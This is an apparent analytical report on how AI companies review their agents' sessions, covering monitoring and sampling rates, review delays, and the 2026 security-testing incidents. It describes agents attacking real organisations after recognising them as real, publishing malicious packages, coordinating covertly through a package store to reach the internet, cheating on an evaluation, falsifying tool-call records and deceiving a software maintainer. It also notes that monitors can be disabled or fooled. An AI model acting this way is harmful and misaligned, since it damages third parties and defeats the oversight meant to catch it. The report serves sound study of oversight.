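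With roughly 100,000 flags a week and 50 sessions read, people see about one flag in 2,000. If 1% of flags are real violations, there are 1,000 violations a week. Even if the filter chose only violations for review, people would read just 5% of them. This would matter less if the violations all repeated one bad behavior, because reviewers could learn most of what they needed from a few examples. They could not do so if the violations had different causes.

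The automated second stage therefore affects the result more than the reviewers do, and Anthropic has tested it less than the monitors. The company says it has not extensively evaluated the repeated summarising or the human review. A summary can mislead a careful reader by leaving out the step that mattered. For example, the library session could be summarised as "tested the booking site and reported a possible weakness", which is accurate but gives a reviewer no reason to open the record.

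### Activity outside the monitors' reach

Sampling rates apply only to sessions that enter the monitoring system. In one case from the August report that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's AI use, and its offline monitors did not cover it. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off. One sub-agent deleted many other jobs on the cluster.

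Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. New blocking controls would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from running without permission checks. However, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters when the report was published.

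An empty review queue may mean that nothing went wrong or that flags are not reaching it. In one case, which did not involve agent sessions, traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran from May 2025 to April 2026 without the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biology requests. The traffic included some 133 million exchanges involving about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so nothing reached a reviewer and no record indicated that anything was missing. A later automated search of the stored transcripts flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

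The August report describes Anthropic's coverage in mid-July. After that month's incidents and the repairs that followed, Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of agent use with its frontier models inside the company. It gave no new sampling rates, so the figures in the table may understate present coverage. Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI also claims to monitor its frontier models in most deployment settings, but not all.

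### One session in a million

Neither company publishes a human-read share. For Anthropic, Pistillo and colleagues worked one out from three numbers. The company reports about 100,000 flags a week, a flag rate of one to two transcripts in every thousand, and about 50 sessions a week read by people. Dividing the flags by the flag rate gives the number of transcripts:

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million a week, or 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million a week.

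Dividing the 50 sessions by those totals gives the human-read share:

50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%, or 50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005%.

People would then be reading one transcript in one or two million. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on several assumptions about what Anthropic counted.

The first assumption is that the flag rate applies to all transcripts. If it applies only to those the monitors read, the total is too low wherever monitoring is partial. For example, the monitors might read 60 million transcripts in a week, 59.9 million from fully covered traffic and 100,000 from traffic sampled at 0.2%. Those 100,000 would represent 50 million transcripts, so the true total would be almost 110 million and the human-read share would fall by nearly half. Anthropic's figures also cover only its most-used internal platform, so activity elsewhere would lower the share further unless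 people read sessions there too.

The calculation also assumes that a flagged "transcript" is the same unit as a "trajectory" that a reviewer sees, which may not be true. The same work reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If they produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each agent would have finished one every three to six minutes, around the clock. Some agents do work in such short bursts, and the 30,000 figure may exclude other kinds of traffic. Still, the pace suggests that many transcripts are fragments, such as the logs of sub-agents or single automated calls. If an average session produced 20 transcripts and reviewers read whole sessions, the human-read share would be 20 times higher, at 0.001% to 0.002%.

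Finally, the 50 sessions include only those that reach dedicated safety reviewers. The appendices to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) list other kinds of oversight, including informal monitoring by staff as they use the models, checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring. An engineer who notices that an agent has edited the wrong file has reviewed part of a session, although nobody counts it. However, the engineer is looking at work they requested and may never look at the steps the agent took to produce it.

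Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting in March that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions for human review (one in 100,000 to one in 10,000). That is 10 to 200 times the share calculated for Anthropic, but the gap probably reflects a difference in units more than in diligence. If Anthropic's sessions averaged 20 transcripts, its share would fall at the bottom of OpenAI's range. OpenAI's figure also covers only coding sessions and is some months older.

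Pistillo and colleagues' more cautious statement, that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, still holds after all these corrections. Even the higher Anthropic estimate would reach 0.01% only if sessions averaged 100 transcripts each.

The filter picks the 50 sessions because they look worrying, so they cannot show how common misbehaviour is. A random sample could give a rough estimate, even if it covered the same tiny share of sessions. If reviewers spent one week checking 50 randomly chosen flags that the filter had discarded, and found no violations, up to 6% of discarded flags could still be real violations, or about 6,000 a week at present volumes.

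### From action to halt

Reviewing the right session does little to limit damage if the review comes too late. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. OpenAI has published all three times for one incident, in which an agent reached an external chatbot.

| Stage | Time taken | Share of the total |
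|---|---|---|
| Action to flag | Up to 15 minutes | 9% |
| Flag to start of review | 3 minutes | 2% |
| Start of review to halt | 2.5 hours | 89% |

Almost all the delay in halting this run came after a person had started looking at it. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes. If the 30-minute limit for pausing an agent applied to this run, halting it took five times as long as allowed. Understanding what an agent has done can easily take more than two hours, but a reviewer can pause a run before understanding it.

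Between the start of OpenAI's review and the halt, an agent as fast as the autonomous system that Lovelace and colleagues tested could have completed at least five break-ins like those on their harder practice machines, one after another. In the 15 minutes before the flag, it could have got more than halfway through one.

Anthropic usually takes much longer, with most reviews happening within a week. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's times come from a single incident it chose to publish, while Anthropic described its general practice. The reviews also serve different purposes, since a review a week later can lead only to corrections, which require that the record still exists. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests over time. That would leave about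 three weeks for follow-up after a typical review.

A sudden rise in flags would lengthen every queue. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a team that reads 50 sessions a week, which would need 100 weeks to clear them. They concede that reviewers could work faster in an emergency. The 100-week figure also depends on reading every flag separately. Flags from one incident usually share a cause, and once a reviewer has recognised it, the team can halt all the affected agents and sort the flags afterwards. The greater danger is that reviewers miss unrelated violations. If the filter keeps sending them the 50 most alarming sessions, one incident could fill the list for weeks and keep less alarming violations off it.

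### The argument over filtering first

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of AI output leave reviewers with two poor options, approving the work without real scrutiny or handing the review to more AI agents. On this view, human review at the companies is largely nominal, because a person may be formally in charge of a decision that AI has in effect already made.

Automated systems dismiss 99,950 of Anthropic's flags without human review. The criticism of rubber-stamping fits these dismissals better than it fits the 50 sessions people read, because a team with so few to read can spend hours on each.

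In Anthropic's review of training environments, the tasks on which it trains models, every flagged environment needed a human decision. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were arising faster than it could filter or fix them. It froze changes for about a month in April and found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Anthropic does not attribute those mistakes to overwork, but they show that sending every flag to a person does not guarantee sound decisions.

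Filtering also rests on an argument about repetition. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document by the blogger thezvi, summarises one of Anthropic's claims roughly as follows: to cause a catastrophe even once, a model would have to think about it so often that a monitor would catch it at least once. The claim has some merit, because a monitor that reads 0.2% of exchanges can reveal a persistent habit even though it misses nearly every isolated act. It has a 0.2% chance of reading a single bad exchange, but an 86% chance of reading at least one of 1,000.

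The second filter weakens the argument. If the monitor flags every bad exchange it reads but the filter passes only one flag in ten to a person, the chance that a person sees any of the 1,000 falls to about 18%. It would fall further if the filter had learned to treat that kind of behaviour as a routine false alarm, because then repetition would not help. thezvi also questions whether dangerous misbehaviour would look any different from the milder kinds that companies already detect and tolerate.

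In security testing, isolated acts matter most. One attack on a stranger's computer is serious even if the agent never attempts another, so it isn't enough to argue that sampling would reveal a habit. thezvi asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice problems when it found its July incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search old test runs.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested the monitors from the inside. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a researcher playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for current models, which have to plan where the monitors can see it. This supports filtering as long as models' written reasoning remains visible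 and informative.

In October 2026 METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues, citing that review, write that Anthropic acknowledged there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". Anthropic withheld the details from the public version of its report to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is sensible for security, but outsiders must largely trust the company's assessment of those weaknesses.

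In February, Anthropic wrote that sabotage by its models would be very unlikely if people reviewed and reworked everything the models did. It considered sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, with the likelihood depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the summer's cyber incidents, although ai.rud.is notes that the company thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low".

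The companies are right that people cannot read everything first, and reading more of the same filtered list would help only modestly. With ten times as many reviewers, Anthropic would read 500 of 100,000 flags a week. Those reviewers would do more good if they spent part of their time on random samples of what the filter had discarded. Neither company has published a test of how reliably its human reviewers recognise a real violation, so the value of human review is uncertain even for the sessions that reach it.

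### What formal rules expect of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what human overseers of high-risk AI systems must be able to do. They must understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice abnormal behaviour, and be able to interpret its output correctly. The article includes a specific warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

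The Act defines high risk largely by use, such as hiring, credit scoring or operating critical infrastructure. It generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover a company's review of its own agents in pre-release security tests. These duties were originally due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

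The article is still a useful standard of comparison. A researcher who reads a session a week later may understand it perfectly but can no longer interrupt it. OpenAI's internal reviewers can stop an agent, but the chatbot incident shows that reviewers with that power may not use it promptly. A customer who receives only a category of concern can stop their own agent but has to look elsewhere for evidence that they should.

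Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its August 2026 rules for outside testers. The rules apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own software or test environments, and Anthropic also follows them internally. Customers who use its ordinary, safeguarded models are exempt.

By default, the test environment should have no internet access and no outside connection except to the model itself, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Before the first run, the model should look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The tester should also confirm beforehand that the task is solvable, because agents often look for a way around an impossible task or an offline target. The prompt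 should set the scope with an instruction, such as not to access the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet access. That claim can be false, as it was in Anthropic's own incidents, and the model may then be unable to tell whether the systems it finds are real.

During the run, a monitor should continuously compare the model's reasoning, actions and network activity with the stated scope. If the model breaks the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Ending the run before a reviewer decides what to do removes the longest delay in the OpenAI incident. False alarms will end some legitimate tests, but this is acceptable when repeating a test costs a few dollars, as it did for Lovelace and colleagues.

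The reviewer then has to establish what the agent did before the monitor intervened, rather than stop the agent, and check whether other runs did the same. The published rules set no deadline for this and do not require anyone to read a sample of the runs that raised no alarm. A tester could follow all the rules and still have no estimate of how many violations its monitor had missed.

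## What the security-testing incidents of 2026 showed about review

From January 2026 on, agents running Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests, and nobody at the company noticed. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. By the next day, it had found three incidents. Evidence of the oldest had been in stored sessions since April.

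### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four incidents in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing partner. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

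In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and went on to break into third parties' systems. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others but does not consider it more severe.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. Each time, it continued after recognising that the company's systems were real.

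An internal research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the application was unrelated to the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public Python package registry, and 15 machines outside the test installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

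None of the affected organisations alerted Anthropic to the incidents it found in July. Anthropic tried to notify all three but could reach only two, and neither had detected the activity. The package registry's automated systems removed the harmful software within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of that episode from its own search.

### What a reader would have had to notice

A reviewer who opened one of these sessions would first have read a prompt describing a closed simulation. To recognise the incident, the reviewer would have had to doubt that description. Designers of such exercises deliberately include realistic company names and web addresses, so these would not have been enough reason to doubt it.

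According to Anthropic's timeline of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 session, the model reached the internet at about action 30. At action 81 it remarked that the registry's defences looked like those of the real internet. At action 82 it reasoned that publishing the software on the real registry would be an attack and unacceptable, then decided that the registry was probably simulated. It spent hundreds more actions trying to open email accounts, looking for a phone number and briefly seeking money to pay for one, steps that few exercises would require.

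At ten seconds an action, a person reading from the beginning would have reached action 82 in about 14 minutes. The model published the software at about action 1,400. If it worked at an even pace, that was 7 to 24 hours after action 82, depending on where in the 10-to-34-hour range this run fell. Someone reading the session as it unfolded would have had time to stop the model before it published. A quick look at the last few steps would also have revealed the problem, because the session ended while the model was preparing a second harmful package, but by then the first was already published.

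In the Opus 4.7 sessions, the company's name would have reassured a reviewer because it matched the name in the exercise. The clearest warning was in the model's reasoning, which acknowledged in every run that the system was real. In two runs, the model dismissed this by assuming that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the research model's session, the scan of 9,000 targets was suspicious in itself because the task named one machine. In the January session, an agent tried to abandon its task, which a monitor could easily flag for human review.

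Probably no one was reading the transcripts at the time, because Anthropic generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. A hurried reader could still have accepted the simulation explanation, as Anthropic largely did in July before revising its view of what the models believed.

Anthropic did not give the size of that sample. A random 10% sample of all runs would have had a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven, and a 1% sample would have had a 7% chance. The automated reviewer would then have had to detect the incident in the run. When Anthropic later tested its new offline monitors on these sessions, they missed the Mythos 5 incident.

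Anthropic wrote in July that both it and Irregular, the testing company, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Neither company knew that the connection was open. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises new protocols to prevent test setup errors. These should remove the cause of these incidents, but they would not help a reviewer recognise an incident with a different cause.

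### The first search and the transcripts it missed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the search. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. Once Anthropic decided to look for agents that had reached the internet, automated tools found them in about a day. This suggests that the earlier failure to find them had little to do with the difficulty of reading the sessions.

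The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Because the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly, it relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found the January incident, the fourth, among them. The missed transcripts seem not to have been among the 141,006 runs, in which case even a perfect review of those runs would not have found that incident.

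The hasty first reading also appears to have understated one of the incidents it did find. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks. It gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

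### The second search

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. The search covered all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to security, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. An automated scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed.

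People could not have done the second stage by hand. Reading 9.2 million transcripts would take more than 3,500 reviewers a year, assuming half an hour per transcript and 25 hours of reading a week each.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This does not rule out lesser breaches, such as the library agent's visit to a machine outside its scope. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had made use of several configuration errors in its test environments, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

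The second search found all four incidents again, but this doesn't establish a recall of 100%, because nobody knows how many real cases there are. The company had already found the four with similar automated tools, so they are probably the kind that such tools find easily. Anthropic also designed the second search after it had seen these incidents.

Suppose the transcripts contain ten serious incidents. Four leave obvious traces that every search picks up, and six leave traces that the tools cannot recognise. The first and second searches both find the same four. Measured against those known cases, the second search has a recall of 100%, but its true recall is 40%. Further searches of the same kind would also appear to have missed nothing.

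Even if the known incidents had been a random sample of all incidents, four would be too few to show how many the search misses. If a search has probability r of finding any one incident, its chance of finding all four is r⁴, which is 5% when r is about 0.47. Finding all four would therefore be compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents.

A random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would not settle the matter either. Even if 3,000 sampled transcripts were all clean, up to 472,000 of the total could still be bad, by the rule of three. A seeded test would give more information for the same effort. Anthropic could mix the real sessions with altered ones containing known break-ins, including kinds unlike the four it has found, and count how many of the altered sessions the search returned.

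The second search makes it less likely that many more incidents like the known four remain in those transcripts. This is useful because the same configuration error could have affected other runs of the same exercises. The search gives much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no obvious sign of internet access.

### Alerts that people read at OpenAI

OpenAI staff saw warning signs three times before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents involved had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared internal package store. In May, during training, some began using the store to leave messages for one another, and then found a way through it to the internet. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, while the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can exploit software weaknesses.

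OpenAI's technical report allows a fairly complete reconstruction of who looked at what.

| Date | What drew attention | Who looked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The activity continued in other runs |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network | Responders, including on-call staff | They traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
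| 5 July | A monitoring alert after the package store failed | Incident responders | They found that agents had taken control of the store, and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests linked to the package store | Incident responders | They stopped the evaluation and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, the monitoring tool raised an alert and people responded, but the test continued. The responders had discovered that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. Perhaps tracing the alert to a security test seemed to explain it, because scanning a network is normal work for a security-testing agent.

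The responders on 5 July found a more serious compromise and repaired it by removing the shared credential from new research workloads and blocking the weakness that the agents had used. By 8 July, however, agents had found another way to the internet. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June.

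The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack ended. It concerned the agents' actions against OpenAI's infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its intrusion, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event.

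More reviewers for flagged sessions would not have changed this sequence much. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding, so the automated alerts came from ordinary security and infrastructure tools. These tools detected scans, failures and unusual requests, but the responders had to work out what the agents were trying to do, and each group dealt with the immediate problem it saw.

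OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for pausing agents addresses the decision made in June. The June alert was genuine, so the rule would have stopped the run. OpenAI is also defining who has the authority to halt a test and building a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered an alert. Both changes could still fail in a case like the one in May, when a team noticed strange behaviour without any alarm, unless staff know they are expected to report it. OpenAI says its new protocol will cover detection by employees as well as by monitors.

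### Reading 1,300 sessions after the attack

Outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to establish what the agents had done. They worked on behalf of METR, and one came from the research organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

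The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens. Even if each were only a million tokens long, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description.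 Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

The choice of transcripts also affected what the reviewers could learn. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They did not receive a larger set until their third visit. It contained 1,196 transcripts, overlapped with the first set, and came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The reviewers revised their report considerably as a result. Until that visit, they had also thought that a label found throughout the messages was the name of a project phase, but it was the name of an agent that was coordinating much of the work.

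Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their collection was with a test that Anthropic's second search did not use. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the session that wrote each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. The test is informative because the messages came from the package store's records, which were independent of the transcripts. It could not detect agents that never posted on the board, and many of the collected transcripts were missing some activity.

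The investigators had less success measuring how reliable the transcripts were. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified parts of the record of their tool calls, apparently as small experiments on the automated scorer. An automated sweep found 96 such transcripts but missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including the case of the agent that had started the message board. The sweep's recall was therefore below 100%, but these misses are not enough to estimate it.

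The investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's handling of the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. The account of who received each alert, and what they decided, therefore comes only from OpenAI.

### Three days at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident of its own while the test was still running. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs comparing seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and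 invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's session within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

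Review was fast once it started, but the alert came up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. The alert also depended on the agent's use of an anonymity network. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, general monitoring might not have flagged the traffic, because internet access was allowed. AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing it.

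Meanwhile, people outside AISI had limited the damage. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. They were reviewing a contribution to their own software and did not know a test was under way. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Over the following days, AISI examined all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, which was possible because the set was small. Through this full review, AISI discovered that a GPT-5.6 Sol run had involved two of the unsanctioned actions, which the original alert about Mythos 5 would not have revealed.

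### Meta, Google and the companies that have reported nothing

Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test (Fortune, 2026). *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the company that had also built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents. A letter released by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questions whether Meta's real-time anomaly detection was adequate. For review, detection matters more than the configuration error, because a developer that relies on a partner's isolation still needs a way to notice when it fails.

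Google does not appear to have disclosed a comparable incident. When a developer reports nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether nothing happened, the developer did not search, or it searched and missed something. METR (2026) did report a search, writing on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### From cases to rates

One documented miss disproves a claim that a review process would always catch a serious break-in. A detailed case can also help a company choose a remedy. Anthropic needed a human or automated reviewer for its evaluation sessions, while OpenAI's responders in June needed a rule requiring them to stop the run. But the cases cannot establish how often agents commit such break-ins or how often reviewers miss them, and the rates obtained by dividing the published numbers differ widely.

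| Set of sessions | Involved in incidents | Total | Result of dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's second search | 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| ExploitGym agents at OpenAI | About 700 | Tens of thousands | A few per cent |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | 9 runs | 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |

The AISI figure in the table, also given in Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), is more than ten million times the figure from Anthropic's second search. Most of the difference comes from what the totals include. Anthropic's two searches concern nearly the same incidents, but the second total counts transcripts instead of runs and includes a vast number from training and other work in which a break-in was much less likely.

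AISI's figure has the clearest meaning because AISI reviewed every run in a defined set, but it applies only to the conditions of that test. The agents had open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the nine runs out of 43 are weaker evidence than nine independent failures would be.

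Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's one all involved exercises or environments from Irregular in which internet access was open by mistake, so they may be closer to one observation of a shared weakness than to five separate ones. The number of public incidents also depends on who has searched for them, and Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's disclosure.

AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. Any further cases it finds will add to what is known about how reviews fail. If it finds none, that will be evidence that such behaviour is rare only if AISI also publishes which runs it covered and how well its methods detect incidents they were not designed for.

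## Experiments on how well people review

Estimating what a review system catches requires knowing how often its reviewers recognise a violation in a session they have opened. Nobody has published that rate for agent sessions. Psychologists have measured similar abilities in students, radiologists and airport screeners for decades, and several groups have recently begun to test people who work with AI agents.

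### Relying on the machine's answer

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that measured both. In it, 80 students did a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some with gauges alone. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about 65% of the time, although their gauges were correct.

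*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and traces both errors to attention. People with several tasks look away from whatever a machine seems to be handling well, and even when they look at the right gauge, they may not take in what it shows. The effect appeared in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it.

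Reviewers who start from a model's summary, as Anthropic's do, can make both errors. If the summary mentioned only the unproven weakness at step 6 of the library session, a reviewer could confirm that fault and miss the out-of-scope visit at step 4, which would be an omission error. If the summary wrongly stated that the agent had entered the staff page, a reviewer who accepted this despite the words "Access refused" would make a commission error.

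People check more when they expect to answer for a decision. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable verified more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite the experiment, expect their own audits to have the same effect on AI researchers. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. A review team that answers only for the number of flags it closes each week has no comparable reason to check.

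### Missing what is rarely there

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Two changes in behaviour help explain this. After many empty pictures, people stop searching sooner, often before they have looked everywhere. They also want stronger evidence before they call a doubtful shape a target, because nearly every doubtful shape so far has been harmless.

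The effect also occurs in skilled professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast-screening practice, where fewer than 1% of cases are positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Radiologists who read the same 100 cases as a separate set, half of them positive, missed 12%.

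A reviewer whose monitor has a precision of 8% sees a real violation in about one of every twelve flagged sessions, which is close to the one-in-ten condition. Violations are much rarer in random samples of unflagged sessions, possibly below one in ten thousand, yet a company needs these samples to learn what its monitor missed. If a reader who misses 30% of violations finds none in 300 unflagged sessions, the upper limit on the violation rate is 3/(0.7 × 300), or 1.4%, instead of the 1% for a reader who misses none. The reader's true miss rate could be higher than 30%, because Wolfe and colleagues tested nothing rarer than one in a hundred.

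Reading a session is different from looking at a picture, but Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar pattern with email. In *Hacking the Human*, people detected malicious messages less reliably when these made up 1% of their mail than when they made up 20%. A reader may have several chances to notice a problem in a long session, as with the attempts to open email accounts in the Mythos 5 session, but can also stop paying attention over hundreds of harmless steps.

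Practice can counter part of the effect. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a sensible standard during long stretches when targets were rare.

### Alert fatigue

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch a company's networks for attacks, already do much the same work as someone reading mostly harmless flags. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. For many of the alarms the practitioners regarded as false, the tool had correctly detected what it was built to detect, but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. The researchers call such alarms benign triggers, and a penetration test can produce them at almost every step.

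People respond less to an alert the more often they see it. They also learn from experience that the innocent explanation is usually right, so they stop looking once they have found one. This is reasonable for any single alert, but it fails when a real attack resembles routine work. In a security test, reviewers can innocently explain nearly every flag by saying that the agent was told to attack something.

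Experimental evidence that false alarms harm review is weaker than analysts' complaints suggest. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023), one group reviewed alerts that were 50% false and another reviewed alerts that were 86% false. The second group's median precision was 47% lower and its work took 40% longer, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

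Precision would have dropped even if nobody had become less careful. Suppose people in both groups recognise 80% of real attacks and wrongly accept 20% of false alarms. Out of 100 alerts, the first group would confirm 40 real attacks and 10 false alarms, a precision of 80%. The second would confirm about 11 real attacks and 17 false alarms, a precision of 39%. The experiment was also too short to show the effects of fatigue over months of the same work.

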